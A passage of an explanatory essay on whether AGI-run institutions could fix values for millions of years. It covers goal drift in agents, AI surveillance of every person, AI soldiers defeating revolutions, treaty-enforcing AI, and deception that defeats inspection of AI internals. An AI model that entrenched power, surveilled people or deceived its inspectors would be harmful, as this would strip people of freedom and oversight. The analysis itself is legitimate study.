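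There is no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of an AI that changes its priorities, which may be a correct response to new intelligence or a misunderstanding of its commander's intent. An institution that lasted a million years would face the same question on a much larger scale. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score can hide. An agent may lose its aim altogether, or it may remember the aim but lose track of what it refers to. Repeating the aim might fix the first failure but would do little for the second.

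We can learn very little from these experiments about drift over millions of years. Menon and colleagues ran each model through the pressure test ten times, or 300 steps. Even if every step had been independent and free of drift, the results would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a drift rate of up to 1% per step. At that rate, an agent would almost certainly drift within a thousand steps. The models also did no lasting learning during the tests, so starting a new conversation would have undone any drift. Finnveden and colleagues worry about drift from years of learning that permanently changes a system, which none of these experiments measured. The experiments do suggest that drift is a real engineering problem, and that it can shrink quickly from one generation of models to the next.

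### Disasters, rebels and aliens

If the AI systems stay loyal, something outside the institution would have to bring it down. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is about one in a million per year, the same risk as the common cause in the storage example. A constant risk of that size would probably end an order within a few million years.

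However, an institution run by AI should be harder to destroy than humanity. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly because dust blocks the sun for several years and kills crops. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. They can't catch biological diseases, and error correction would make it very hard for computer viruses to evolve by themselves, because evolution needs copying errors. The institution could also learn to deflect asteroids. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could probably last at least millions of years on Earth.

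In one to two billion years, the brightening sun will kill all plants and animals on Earth, so the institution would have to move. It could settle a few nearby star systems and send messages between them with delays of a few years. If it spread across whole galaxies, its distant parts could no longer consult one another, but each could carry an exact copy of the original aims and of the rules for settling disputes if they ever met again.

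If an institution needed no human workers or soldiers, rebels could not bring it down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and the institution could watch for that. In an extreme case, it might assign a loyal AGI to each person to watch them all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably have at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a thousandfold fall would bring the cost below 1% of that output.

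Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely. Preventing anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving to found a civilisation elsewhere, might be enough. The institution might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, since its systems could fail to understand what a smarter one was planning. If the founders wanted, it could let citizens vote on changes while keeping the power to defeat any revolution.

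Their main uncertainty is about hacking. If a central institution's systems all ran on similar software, one attack might disable it everywhere, whereas many separate governments would probably not all fail at once.

Alien civilisations are the one outside threat that the institution could not prevent by controlling everything around it, because they could already be stronger than it at first contact. The best models that Finnveden and colleagues know of put first contact billions of years away, so aliens are unlikely to matter over a few million years. The danger might also end eventually, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

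### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes three other ways people could control the distant future after AGI. The first is immortality. He imagines Stalin copying his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

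The example is not very convincing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain may fight one another, because each wants its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would presumably want to be in charge. An AGI could imitate Stalin's policies without sharing his desire for personal power, but the regime would then be stable because of how its designers had built the AGI, and immortality alone would explain little of that stability. This agrees with Hanson's criticism.

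The second is to design the next generation. Most new minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. Parents may one day be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then rule without spies or prisons, because his subjects would sincerely support him. MacAskill worries that designing the next generation could entrench a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works similarly, it may stop once each generation can give its own views to the next.

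The third is self-modification. People might learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and some would use this to make a belief permanent. A religious believer could choose to be certain of the faith whatever the evidence, and a party member could show loyalty by making themselves unable to leave. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish.

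The same tools could make values change faster because, as Tomasik points out, people can easily edit a computer's goals. He thinks human cultures agree on some basic principles partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly, and that this limit on change would disappear if people could redesign minds at will. Whether the tools stabilise values therefore depends largely on who controls them. A single institution could use them to give every new mind the same aims, while billions of people making their own choices would probably produce much more variety.

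Even then, anyone who chose an unshakeable belief would never give it up, so more and more of the original population might end up with fixed values. Their share could still fall if people with open minds created new minds faster. Society could also keep changing even if every individual's values were fixed. Tomasik quotes Hanson's remark that AIs with protected values would still be subject to competition and shifts in influence. For example, a hundred groups of unchangeable believers could take turns in power for ever without anyone changing their mind.

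### Possible at what cost, and for how long?

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption, but less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing reason why an AI's values could not be completely stable, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of change.

They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without any progress. It could give up economic growth, science and philosophy, and so avoid nearly everything that might change its values. To last billions of years or more, it would need enough technology to leave the Earth, and it might encounter aliens or some physical event that nobody has predicted. People have studied the universe scientifically for only a few centuries, which is little to go on when forecasting the next trillion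 years. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and that estimate already includes the other doubts.

Confidence that an institution could keep its aims for millions of years may be a little too high. An institution that halts inquiry avoids being led astray by new ideas, but it also loses its best chance of finding flaws it already has. If its software had an undiscovered weakness, the weakness would still be there a million years later, and a single rebel who found it might be able to overthrow the institution. The institution could let a few trusted systems search for such flaws, but it would then have to ensure that the search didn't change those systems. So it has to accept some risk of drift or some risk from hidden flaws, and nobody knows how small it could make both at once.

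None of this shows that such an institution is likely to exist. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that someone could build one, given enough effort and agreement. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its own founders could never change. And if stability required a society to give up 99% of what it might otherwise achieve, it would be possible in principle but not worthwhile for most people.

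Suppose there is a 60% chance that very stable institutions are possible, a 30% chance that a dominant institution will form in the first century after AGI, a 30% chance that it will then try to fix its aims, and a 70% chance that it will succeed. Multiplying these gives slightly under 4%. If the same opportunity arose in every later century, the total would rise towards 60%, the chance that such institutions are possible at all.

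This calculation assumes that stability takes deliberate effort. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that values could settle without such effort if technology stopped producing surprises, people stopped ageing, AI was easy to align with any goal, and no goal made an AI better at gaining power than AIs with other goals. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But this is a forecast about path dependence, and most of it could come true even if no institution kept its aims for a million years.

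## What happens if several powers go on competing?

An institution that keeps its aims for millions of years must also stay free of serious rivals for that long. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would have covered only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A long-run forecast therefore needs some view of what happens when several powers compete and none wins outright.

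Competing powers could converge, with all of them adopting whatever spreads best. They could also replace one another in a cycle, with each kind of power giving way to another that can beat it. Or they could become so hard to attack that the balance between them never changes again.

### Convergence on whatever spreads best

Selection can work without anyone fighting. Suppose 99% of a population spends part of its income on music, games and holidays. The other 1% spends everything on expansion, so its numbers grow 0.1% a year faster. If children keep their parents' habits, the expanders will outnumber everyone else by about 220 to one after 10,000 years. In the future Karnofsky calls "predictable competition", something like this has happened across most of the galaxy.

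Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways continued competition could go badly. In one, people who exist as software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, much as a company outsources its accounting. The economy ends up productive, but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and dancing, because rivals who only work make more copies of themselves. Bostrom thinks people may have evolved some of these activities as displays of qualities that are hard to fake. Minds that could prove those qualities more easily would have less reason to keep the activities. His remedy is a singleton, a single power governing the whole world, because a country that restrained its own fastest-growing members would fall behind the others.

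Hanson agrees that competition could end in stable values, but he worries more about attempts to prevent this by regulating competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he accuses MacAskill of confusing one power imposing its values on everyone with decentralised competition making the "fittest" values the most common in a stable universe. The second process depends on a stable universe because the fittest values can keep changing for as long as circumstances do. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if people set up central bodies to regulate competition. MacAskill has suggested rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust laws stop one firm from dominating a market. Any body strong enough to enforce those rules on the largest countries could probably lock in values too.

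Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This definition doesn't require the world to settle, so an evolutionary future could in principle keep changing for ever. But Assadi describes two ways its effects could last. If technology eventually stops advancing, one set of practices might stay the most advantageous indefinitely. Competition might also change what the competitors want, so that if they later gained control of the future, they would choose something their ancestors would have rejected.

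Modern life may make selection look weaker than it usually is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage, yet they manage well. He gives two reasons why such practices survive: incomes are far above subsistence, so societies can afford them, and technology changes too quickly for selection to take full effect at any one stage. Neither condition has to last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push people back towards subsistence.

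Assadi thinks at least one of three things is needed to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets at least a 12.5% chance that competition shapes the future. To get below 1%, they would need to be about 80% confident in each safeguard, or almost certain of one. The calculation assumes that competition always shapes the future if all three safeguards are missing. Assadi also multiplies the result by the chance that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI.

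Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an objection to that assumption. Selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. A group that loves music could save and expand as hard as groups that value only expansion for as long as it faced rivals, then spend its wealth on music once it was safe. Competition would weed out impatient groups but leave the survivors' values as varied as before. This seems right, but the group would have to keep loving music through thousands of years of behaving as though it didn't. The competition would also have to end at some point, or the group would never be safe enough to spend its wealth on music.

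### What if selection is too weak?

Hanson's work since 2024 is about a failure of the process that is supposed to produce convergence. In the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he said that the first function of natural selection is to stop things getting worse. Circumstances change and cultures drift at random, so some cultures are always moving away from what currently works. Selection can correct this only if there are many different cultures, the unsuccessful ones shrink or disappear, and neither circumstances nor cultures change too fast.

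He thinks these conditions held in 1700. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of which was largely self-sufficient and had perhaps a thousand members. If one of them adopted a harmful marriage custom, famine or war might soon destroy it, and its neighbours would absorb what was left. The world economy had been doubling only about once every thousand years, which left plenty of time to adapt. Since then, governments have merged the peasant cultures into a couple of hundred national ones, and educated elites have come to share much the same culture everywhere. The economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and cultures hardly ever die.

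The claim covers only norms that people can't easily vary on their own, such as those about marriage or what the law should forbid. Hanson mentions payment for organ donors, which he says only Iran allows. If that is a good idea, people have very few chances to see it work. Technology and business practices still evolve quickly, because there are many firms and the bad ones fail.

Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign that culture has drifted off course. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his forecast that the world's population will start to fall, innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), will take a few centuries to repopulate the Earth. If the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America doubled in number every 20 years, they would reach eight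 billion in under 300 years. But they would have to keep their customs, and keep their children in the community, through more than fourteen doublings in a row. They would also have to replace the hospitals, armies and industries of the society that now surrounds them.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions whether cultural selection has broken down. It argues that if the Amish replaced liberal Western culture, this would look like selection working "as intended", and that Hanson's complaints, such as the loss of liberal values, come from inside the losing culture. The criticism is fair, although someone can believe that selection works and still dislike the result. It also means that Hanson's story doesn't really contradict a forecast of convergence, because in it selection among cultures pauses for a few centuries and then resumes through birth rates.

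*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts the collapse, mostly because that prediction assumes that population determines how much innovation there is. For this, Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who described his results as a possibility and "not a forecast". Asked about falling fertility in a separate interview, the anthropologist Robert Boyd said he thought scientific institutions had made progress much less sensitive to the number of people. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

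AI is the larger problem for the forecast. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going with fewer people, but he doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt now looks like the weakest part of his case, given how fast AI has improved. Still, AI would not necessarily stop the cultural drift itself. Cultural variety might be even lower than today if a handful of companies trained nearly all the world's minds, but variety and selection could both return very quickly if many independent groups copied and altered digital minds.

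If Hanson is right, the process he describes might repeat. The insular groups could win, grow rich, merge into one worldwide culture and then drift too. Hanson compares the decline he predicts to Rome's, but two cases are not much evidence of a cycle. The mathematics of competition gives a more general reason to expect cycles, which applies even if selection doesn't weaken.

### Going round in a circle

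Which way of life does best may depend on who else is around. For example, a world might contain three kinds of power: conquerors, traders and fortress states. Conquerors overrun traders, who spend little on defence. Fortress states wear down conquerors, who lose their armies attacking the walls. Traders outgrow fortress states, which keep paying for walls that traders never attack. As in rock-paper-scissors, no kind beats both of the others.

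Replicator dynamics is the standard model of how such a contest develops. Each kind's share of the world grows at a rate equal to its own average payoff minus the average payoff of everyone. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss costs 1, and a meeting between two powers of the same kind is worth 0. If conquerors have 50% of the world, fortress states 30% and traders 20%, their payoffs are:

- conquerors: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, since they beat traders and lose to fortress states;
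- fortress states: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3;
- traders: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The average is zero, so fortress states grow by 30% per unit of time, while conquerors and traders shrink. As fortress states become common, traders start to do well, and then conquerors do well because there are many traders to attack.

Whether this goes on for ever depends on how much a winner gains compared with what the loser loses. Call the gain g and the loss c, and multiply the three shares together. The product is largest when each kind has a third of the world, and it falls to zero if any kind disappears. Under replicator dynamics, it grows at the rate

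(g − c) × (1 − 3m),

where m is the sum of the shares multiplied in pairs. Since m reaches its maximum of 1/3 only when the shares are equal, the second bracket is positive everywhere else. The sign of g − c therefore decides the outcome, provided that all three kinds are present and the shares don't start exactly equal.

| Winner gains | Loser loses | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The shares spiral in to a third each and stay there |
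| 1 | 1 | The shares repeat the same loop for ever |
| 1 | 2 | Each kind dominates in turn, for longer each time |

Even a slight difference between g and c turns the perfect loop into a spiral, but the other two cases are more robust. When powers of different kinds produce more together than powers of the same kind do, as they might through trade, the world settles on a mixture of kinds. When their encounters destroy more than they create, as wars usually do, each kind's share swings more and more widely.

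When rivalry is destructive, each reign is longer than the last by about the same factor. Suppose winners grow by 10% a year and losers shrink by 20%. While conquerors dominate, traders shrink by about 20% a year. When fortress states take over, traders recover by only 10% a year. Their recovery takes about twice as long as their decline did, so the fortress states' reign is about twice as long as the conquerors'. Robert May and Warren Leonard described this pattern in 1975 in a model of three competing species.

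One model of repeated lock-in is a series of reigns, each twice as long as the one before. If the first lasts 100 years, the world will be in its 14th reign after a million years and only its 24th after a billion. Each reign lasts longer than all earlier reigns combined and would look permanent to anyone living in it, but the kind of power that will replace it has been growing since the reign began.

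For the model to describe real powers, several things would have to be true:

- Advantage would have to run in a circle. Nobody has shown that it does for states, and often a strong state is simply strong against everyone.
- The pattern of who beats whom would have to stay the same, although new technology often changes it.
- Powers of every kind would have to meet one another freely.
- The losing kind would have to survive in tiny numbers, however long it waited for its turn.

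The last of these almost certainly fails. With losses of 20% a year, a 100-year reign cuts the losing kind to about two in a billion, or around 20 people in a world of ten billion. The next reign, of 200 years, would leave less than one person. If the traders died out under the conquerors, the fortress states would still defeat the conquerors, but no traders would be left to outgrow the fortress states, so the cycle would end in a settled order. Even a population of 10^30 digital minds would only delay this, because the losing kind would survive the 200-year reign but die out in the 400-year one.

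People might revive a lost way of life from a library, a small sect or a stored mind, but then the reigns would stop lengthening. If the losing kind never fell below a billionth of the world, it would always need about 200 years to recover, and the reigns would settle at roughly that length. Reigns can keep lengthening only if losers can become vanishingly rare without ever dying out. That seems less likely than a regular cycle or a settled order reached by extinction.

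Geography can keep the circle going. In *Local Dispersal Promotes Biodiversity in a Real-Life Game of Rock–Paper–Scissors* (2002), Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One made a poison, the second resisted it, and the third was vulnerable but outgrew the resistant strain. In a shaken flask, where all the strains mixed, the vulnerable bacteria died out first, then the poisoners, and only the resistant ones remained. On a plate, where each bacterium met only its neighbours, all three survived in shifting patches, each strain spreading into the territory of the one it could beat. Powers spread over many planets would be more like the bacteria on the plate. Any one region would keep changing hands, while each power's overall share might hardly change.

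### Borders that nobody can move

The replicator model assumes that a successful power can expand at the expense of others. Under defence dominance, it can't expand without ruinous losses, if at all, so even a badly run power can keep what it has. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Until ocean navigation improved, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not reach the most isolated islanders. Some Andamanese still live much as their ancestors did.

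Past advantages for defenders have been temporary, as MacAskill acknowledges in his Forethought essay on path dependence, which mentions castles and trench warfare. The land walls of Constantinople, built in the fifth century, held for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon helped to breach them in 1453. Within decades, Italian engineers were building low, thick, angled walls that could withstand cannon, and defenders regained much of their advantage. The advantage of trenches was shorter-lived. Between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918, attacks on the Western Front rarely moved the line by more than a few miles, but in 1940 Germany, using tanks and aircraft together, defeated France in six weeks.

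In each case a new weapon or method ended the advantage. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons, so the balance might stay wherever it was, but it could just as well favour attackers as defenders. Assadi considers it unclear which side the most advanced possible technology would help. Power can also change hands despite strong defences. In the age of castles, rulers gained and lost whole kingdoms through marriage, inheritance and bribery.

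Space might favour defenders more reliably, because the distances are so large. A fleet that set out for a star 1,000 light years away at 99% of the speed of light would leave with information about its target that was already 1,000 years old. It would arrive 1,010 years later, unable to call for help. By then the defenders would have had some 2,000 years to build things the attackers didn't know about when they left. But the light from the fleet's departure would reach the defenders only ten years before the fleet did.

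Destroying a target could also be much easier than capturing it. At that speed, a single kilogram carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Powers that could wreck each other's planets but not occupy them might still leave each other alone for fear of revenge. Such deterrence would be a less secure basis for a permanent balance than defence dominance, because a single miscalculation can make it fail.

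If defenders have the advantage, the way the stars are first divided could matter for as long as they last. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft, carrying AGI and tiny construction robots, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful at the time of launch would keep nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. Some systems could later change hands through trade or gifts, but MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first.

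A head start may matter less over long distances than this suggests. For a star 50,000 light years away, a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light can leave 450 years after one travelling at 99% and still arrive first. If settlers kept improving their ships, a rule that rewarded the first arrival would set off a race, and groups that used their resources for anything except speed and expansion would lose ground. The resulting balance would lock in the groups that this race had selected, so it would be another case of convergence. If the powers quickly agreed on a division, there would be less time for this selection to happen.

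Distance also makes the settlers grow apart. Two settlements 10,000 light years apart need 20,000 years to exchange a question and an answer, which is longer than people have been farming. They could hardly share a government in any ordinary sense, and without deliberate safeguards their languages, laws and values would probably diverge. Light crosses a planetary system in hours, so distance gives little protection to rival groups around the same star. Those groups could go on fighting, becoming more alike or taking turns in power while the borders between stars stayed fixed.

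So whether such a galaxy is settled depends on the level of detail, as it does with amended constitutions. Suppose it contains 1,000 independent systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year that a new kind of order takes over inside it. The borders between systems never change, and each system keeps the same order for a million years on average, but a new order arises somewhere in the galaxy every thousand years on average.

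### Treaties that AI enforces

Powers that can hurt each other might still agree to keep the balance of power fixed. People sometimes keep such agreements without a ruler to enforce them. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. The fishers monitored one another, since each had a reason to notice anyone in the wrong spot.

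Agreements between states are harder, partly because a state can't guarantee what it will do later. Suppose two countries dispute 100 provinces, and both believe the first would win a war with 60% probability. War would destroy 20 provinces and give the winner the rest, so on average the first country would end up with 48 and the second with 32. Any split that gives the first between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting. But suppose they agree that the first gets 60, and this raises its chance of winning a later war to 75%. It can then demand up to 80, since the second country could expect only 20 from fighting. If the second country expects this, it may prefer to fight now for an average of 32.

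Assadi discusses several ways two countries could hold each other to an agreement. Both could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke it. They could also jointly build the "treaty bots" proposed by Bostrom and Shulman, robots that would enforce the agreement whatever their makers later wanted. MacAskill describes a more thorough version, in which all the police and military AI in both countries would have the treaty among its goals, and each side would check the other's systems by reading their internal workings. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to interpret AI systems well enough, and that both sides would often want it because wars and trade conflicts are so wasteful.

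The weak point of agreements between competing powers is checking that each side complies. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmful programs that look innocent to expert readers, was about nuclear disarmament. Contestants had to write software that would inspect an object and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it was a real warhead. The winning program covertly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country using it could have dismantled fakes and kept its real weapons. A trained neural network is far harder to read than a short program, and Assadi suspects that AI systems like today's might not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. Future systems might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, since this would help them make agreements, but methods of deception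 could improve just as quickly.

A treaty also freezes only what it covers. If it fixes borders, everything inside them can still change, and a side that grows faster than the other will have more and more reason to look for a way out. A treaty that covered growth, weapons and internal politics, and had its own robots to enforce all three, would be hard to distinguish from a world government. Assadi has the same difficulty with the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), and can't say whether it was one state or several. Under the Articles, the union was "perpetual" and any change required every state's consent, but the new constitution took effect after eleven of the thirteen had ratified it.

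## Would those with power choose to fix the future?

Even if loyal AI could keep an order in place for millions of years, someone would have to want that. One motive is fear of what happens after losing power. Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, tried to protect himself before he stepped down. His government had passed an amnesty for crimes committed in its first years, and its constitution gave him a Senate seat for life. British police still arrested him in London in 1998, and Chile's courts later removed his immunity. A ruler who knows this history may decide that staying in office is safer than relying on any promise of protection.

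People who are certain of a religion or a political doctrine have a different motive, since they expect any later change to be for the worse. Others might want to prevent a catastrophe. The West Germans who wrote the 1949 constitution had seen the Nazis use democratic institutions to take power, so they banned any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar case for some kinds of stability, which Forethought thinks may be crucial to liberal democracy's long-run survival.

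Two powers might race to fix the future even if both would prefer to leave it open. Suppose each values an open future at 10, a future fixed on its own terms at 8, and one fixed on its rival's terms at 0. Waiting yields 10 only if the rival never acts, so a power does better to act first if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to act. If it puts that risk at 5% a year, the cumulative risk passes 20% within five years. The rival can reason the same way, and once each power realises this, it has more reason to fear that the other will act first.

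People with these different motives would fix different features of society. A frightened ruler needs to control who governs, while a believer cares more about which values prevail. Someone who fears only a rival or an engineered plague could leave nearly everything else open to change.

### Reasons to wait

Even selfish rulers have a reason to avoid creating an institution that nobody could ever change, because it would bind them too. A dictator would probably rather lock in his own power than any particular policy, so his laws and beliefs could keep changing for as long as he ruled.

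Doubt about one's own values is another reason to wait. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its values are right. It counts a future fixed on the right values as worth 100, and any other outcome, including losing power, as worth 0. Fixing the future on its current values now would have an expected worth of 80. If 20 years of study would reveal the right values for certain, with a 10% risk of losing power in the meantime, waiting would be worth 90. If study had only a 50% chance of correcting mistaken values, waiting would be worth 81, and a slightly higher risk of losing power would make it better to act now.

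Waiting is therefore most attractive to a government that is already secure. An institution with no rivals could fix the future most easily, but it would also have the least need to hurry, because waiting would carry almost no risk.

However, this only matters to people who think they might be wrong. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that people rarely act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality. Most seem to want more of the things they like, including their own power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would regard the person they might become after long reflection as an undesirable alien creature. Such people would have little reason to leave a decision open for that person.

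### Refusing a reform because of what follows it

Rulers may also keep an order they don't much like. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model societies in which the people with power under today's rules choose tomorrow's rules, which then determine who chooses next. One of their examples has an elite, a middle class and three possible regimes. The numbers in this table are invented but follow the example's rankings.

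| Regime | Who chooses the next regime | Elite's yearly benefit | Middle class's yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 10 | 2 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 12 | 6 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 5 | 9 |

The elite would do better under constitutional monarchy than under absolutism. But constitutional monarchy gives the middle class the power to introduce democracy, which it likes even more. If democracy follows after one year, the elite gains 2 in that year and loses 5 in every later year.

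Let β be how much the elite values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit this year. The later losses are worth 5β/(1 − β) today, so reform benefits the elite only if this is less than the gain of 2, which requires β below 2/7, or about 0.29. Any elite more patient than that will keep absolutism, even though both groups would be better off under constitutional monarchy.

The elite might accept a constitutional monarchy if it took long enough to become a democracy. If they valued each year 95% as much as the year before, the constitutional monarchy would have to last 25 years for them to accept it. At 99.9%, it would have to last about 1,250 years. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would probably be more patient than kings have been, so they might refuse reforms that a king with a normal lifespan would accept.

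A regime is stable if its rulers prefer no alternative, as in a democracy, where the middle class has nothing better to move to. A regime is also stable if its rulers prefer only unstable regimes to it. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because the middle class would leave it for democracy. Absolutism is stable because the elite prefers only constitutional monarchy to it, and that would not last. A society's starting point therefore determines which lasting order it gets. One that starts with absolutism stays there, while one that starts with constitutional monarchy becomes a democracy.

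Adding one more possible regime can reverse this result. Suppose workers in a democracy could set up a socialist state, which they prefer but the middle class likes less than constitutional monarchy. Democracy is now unstable, so the middle class would rather stop at constitutional monarchy. The elite no longer has to fear that reform will lead to democracy, so it gives up absolutism. If new technology keeps making new kinds of order possible, an existing order could become stable or unstable without any change in its own institutions.

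### When no regime is the last

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin prove that, under certain conditions, every society in their model reaches a regime that it never leaves. The number of possible regimes must be finite, and the benefits and the rules about who holds power in each regime must stay fixed. People must also care enough about the future, and two groups with no members in common can't both have the power to impose a change. The other main conditions rule out two kinds of circle:

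- There can't be a loop of regimes in which the rulers of each one prefer the next.
- The people choosing a new regime can't have circular preferences as a group. Suppose three equal factions rank three constitutions as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two factions prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority always wants to replace whichever constitution is in force.

A loop of regimes might form if generals most want to live under merchants, merchants under an elected assembly, and the assembly's voters under generals, with each group ranking its own regime second. If the generals' regime were final, voters in power would hand over to the generals. The merchants, who like military rule least, would then keep their own regime rather than hand over to an assembly that wouldn't last. But if the merchants' regime would last, the generals would hand over to them, so the generals'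 regime can't be final. The same reasoning rules out the other two as final regimes.

Patient rulers may knowingly keep such a cycle going. Suppose each group gets 10 a year under its favourite regime, 4 under its own and 1 under the third. If everyone keeps handing over power, each group averages 5 a year, more than the 4 it would get by staying in office.

Nobody knows whether future rulers would have circular preferences like these. The condition that benefits and powers stay fixed is easier to doubt, because new technology often changes both. In *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), the same three economists allow for shocks that shift power between groups, but they still assume that the number of shocks is finite, so the shocks eventually stop.

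### Switching between democracy and dictatorship

In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) describe how a society can keep changing regimes because people can't make believable promises. In their model, a rich elite controls the dictatorship, and the poor majority can threaten revolution. The threat is greatest in recessions, when turmoil destroys less income. The rich could offer money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the economy recovers and the threat fades. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can then set future taxes themselves.

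Democracy creates the opposite problem. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but they may raise taxes again when the danger has passed. Suppose a coup costs a rich family a fifth of its income that year, so it costs 20 in a normal year and 10 in a recession. If the family expects a coup to save it 15 in taxes before democracy returns, it will support one only in a recession. If 4 of that 15 is this year's tax and the poor cancel it, a coup still saves the family 11, which is more than the 10 it costs. In a more equal country, where a coup might save only 5, the rich would never attempt one.

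This is why Acemoglu and Robinson expect very unequal societies to switch in and out of democracy. Argentina gave all men an effective vote in 1912, but coups ended its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it was restored in 1946, 1973 and 1983. Britain extended the vote in stages from 1832 to 1928 and never withdrew it. Land reform or better schooling for the poor might end the switching by making a country more equal, but the prospect of reform can provoke a coup, as in Chile in 1973.

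The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of them, so many must have had other causes. Argentina switched in and out of democracy several times but has remained a democracy since 1983, so even repeated switching may eventually stop.

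### If AI could enforce promises

In both models, people turn down deals that would benefit them because they can't trust one another's later decisions. AI systems could remove this problem by enforcing agreements within a country, as they might enforce treaties between powers.

In the monarchy example, the middle class could permanently give up its power to introduce democracy. The elite would then agree to constitutional monarchy, which both groups prefer to absolutism. But the society could then no longer become a democracy, which the middle class likes best. The middle class would accept this deal only under absolutism, because under a constitutional monarchy it could introduce democracy without the elite's consent.

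In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, technology that made promises enforceable could stop countries from switching between democracy and dictatorship, but which regime lasted would depend on who held power when the technology arrived. Two similar countries could therefore settle into opposite regimes. In a democracy, the poor could agree to a permanent limit on taxes, which would leave the rich with no reason for a coup. In a dictatorship, the rich could guarantee permanent payments to the poor and never give them the vote.

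The rich might not have to promise anything, though. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds if enough of the poor take part. If AI soldiers could defeat any revolution, who controlled them first would matter more than the size of the tax bill. The next coup might be the last if its leaders controlled the soldiers, but soldiers loyal to a democratic constitution might make coups impossible.

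A deal between classes, like a treaty between powers, would fix only the issues it covered. Two classes that had permanently settled taxes could still disagree about whether millions of new digital minds should vote.

### Would reflection bring agreement?

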